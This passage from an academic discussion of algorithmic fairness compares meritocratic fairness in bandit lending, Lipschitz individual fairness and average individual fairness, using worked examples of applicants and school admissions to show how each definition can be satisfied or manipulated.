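Räz's other recommendation is to preserve order as well as distance where order matters. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, had already proposed a definition based on order, now known as meritocratic fairness. They study a lender who repeatedly chooses among applicants from *k* groups and sees only how the chosen applicant's loan turns out. Write π<sub>*j*</sub> for the probability of choosing applicant *j*, and *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*<sub>*j*</sub>) for that applicant's quality, meaning the expected return to the lender. With high probability, in every round and for every pair,

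$$\pi_j>\pi_{j'}\quad\text{only if}\quad f_j(x_j)>f_{j'}(x_{j'})$$

The lender may never favour a worse applicant over a better one, and must give equally good applicants equal chances. If test scores measure quality, the fold breaks this rule because it gives Cleo a better chance than Ben. The cut-off at 0.55 satisfies the rule, although it admits Ben and rejects Cleo over a difference of 0.10. The Lipschitz condition permits the fold and forbids the cut-off, so neither requirement implies the other. Even together, they permit the uniform shift and the contraction, since the contraction only creates a tie.

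A lender who knows every applicant's quality loses nothing by being fair, since choosing the best applicant is both fair and profitable. Fairness reduces profit while the lender is still learning. Ordinary algorithms experiment, which sometimes means favouring a weaker applicant. The fair algorithm gives applicants equal chances as long as the margins of error around its estimates overlap, directly or through a chain of other applicants. With *k* groups, and leaving out constants, an ordinary algorithm starts to do reasonably well after *k* rounds, but a fair one needs *k*³. For ten groups, that is 1,000 rounds instead of 10. Joseph and colleagues prove that no fair algorithm can improve on this growth rate.

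If quality depends on an unknown checklist, such as a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of recorded facts. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) removes the need to divide applicants into groups, and its algorithms can select several people at once. They favour one person over another only when the first is certain to be better.

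Fleisher's objection to definitions based on merit is that oppression affects who has merit in the first place. Joseph and colleagues allow the same SAT score to mean different things for different groups, for example where wealthy families pay for tutors. This can correct for a score that understates Ben's preparedness. But if South's poor teaching really did leave him less prepared, their definition still ranks him by what he can do now.

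### Do the objections reach the other definitions?

A rule that is (ε, ε′)-fair remains so after universal rejection, a uniform shift, a contraction or a fold, because none of these increases the gap between two people's decisions. The stricter two-sided limit of Friedler and colleagues excludes large contractions and folds. The fold in the table changes the gap between Ana and Cleo by 0.20, so it violates any two-sided limit below 0.20.

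This definition assumes the correct distances in construct space, so nobody can choose a convenient metric. But someone still has to choose ε. If the college sets it below 0.02, the distance between Ana and Ben, every rule passes, as in the fingerprint example. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* identifies poor control over this kind of threshold as a main cause of inconsistent results in Lipschitz audits.

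Rejecting everyone usually violates average individual fairness (AIF), as it did with the ten schools. But AIF holds exactly if the schools get every decision about every pupil wrong, because everyone then has an error rate of 1. A system can also equalize error rates by raising the lower ones. Whoever chooses the tasks has much the same power as whoever chooses a metric.

Under AIF, a manipulator can also target a group without finding an interval where its members are concentrated. Suppose every pupil applies to ten schools, and two of the ten misjudge the pupil. The mistakes are all wrong rejections for pupils from South and all wrong admissions for pupils from North. Every pupil's error rate is 0.2, so AIF holds with α and β both zero. The schools would violate the version that equalises false negative rates, because those rates are zero for pupils from North but not for pupils from South.
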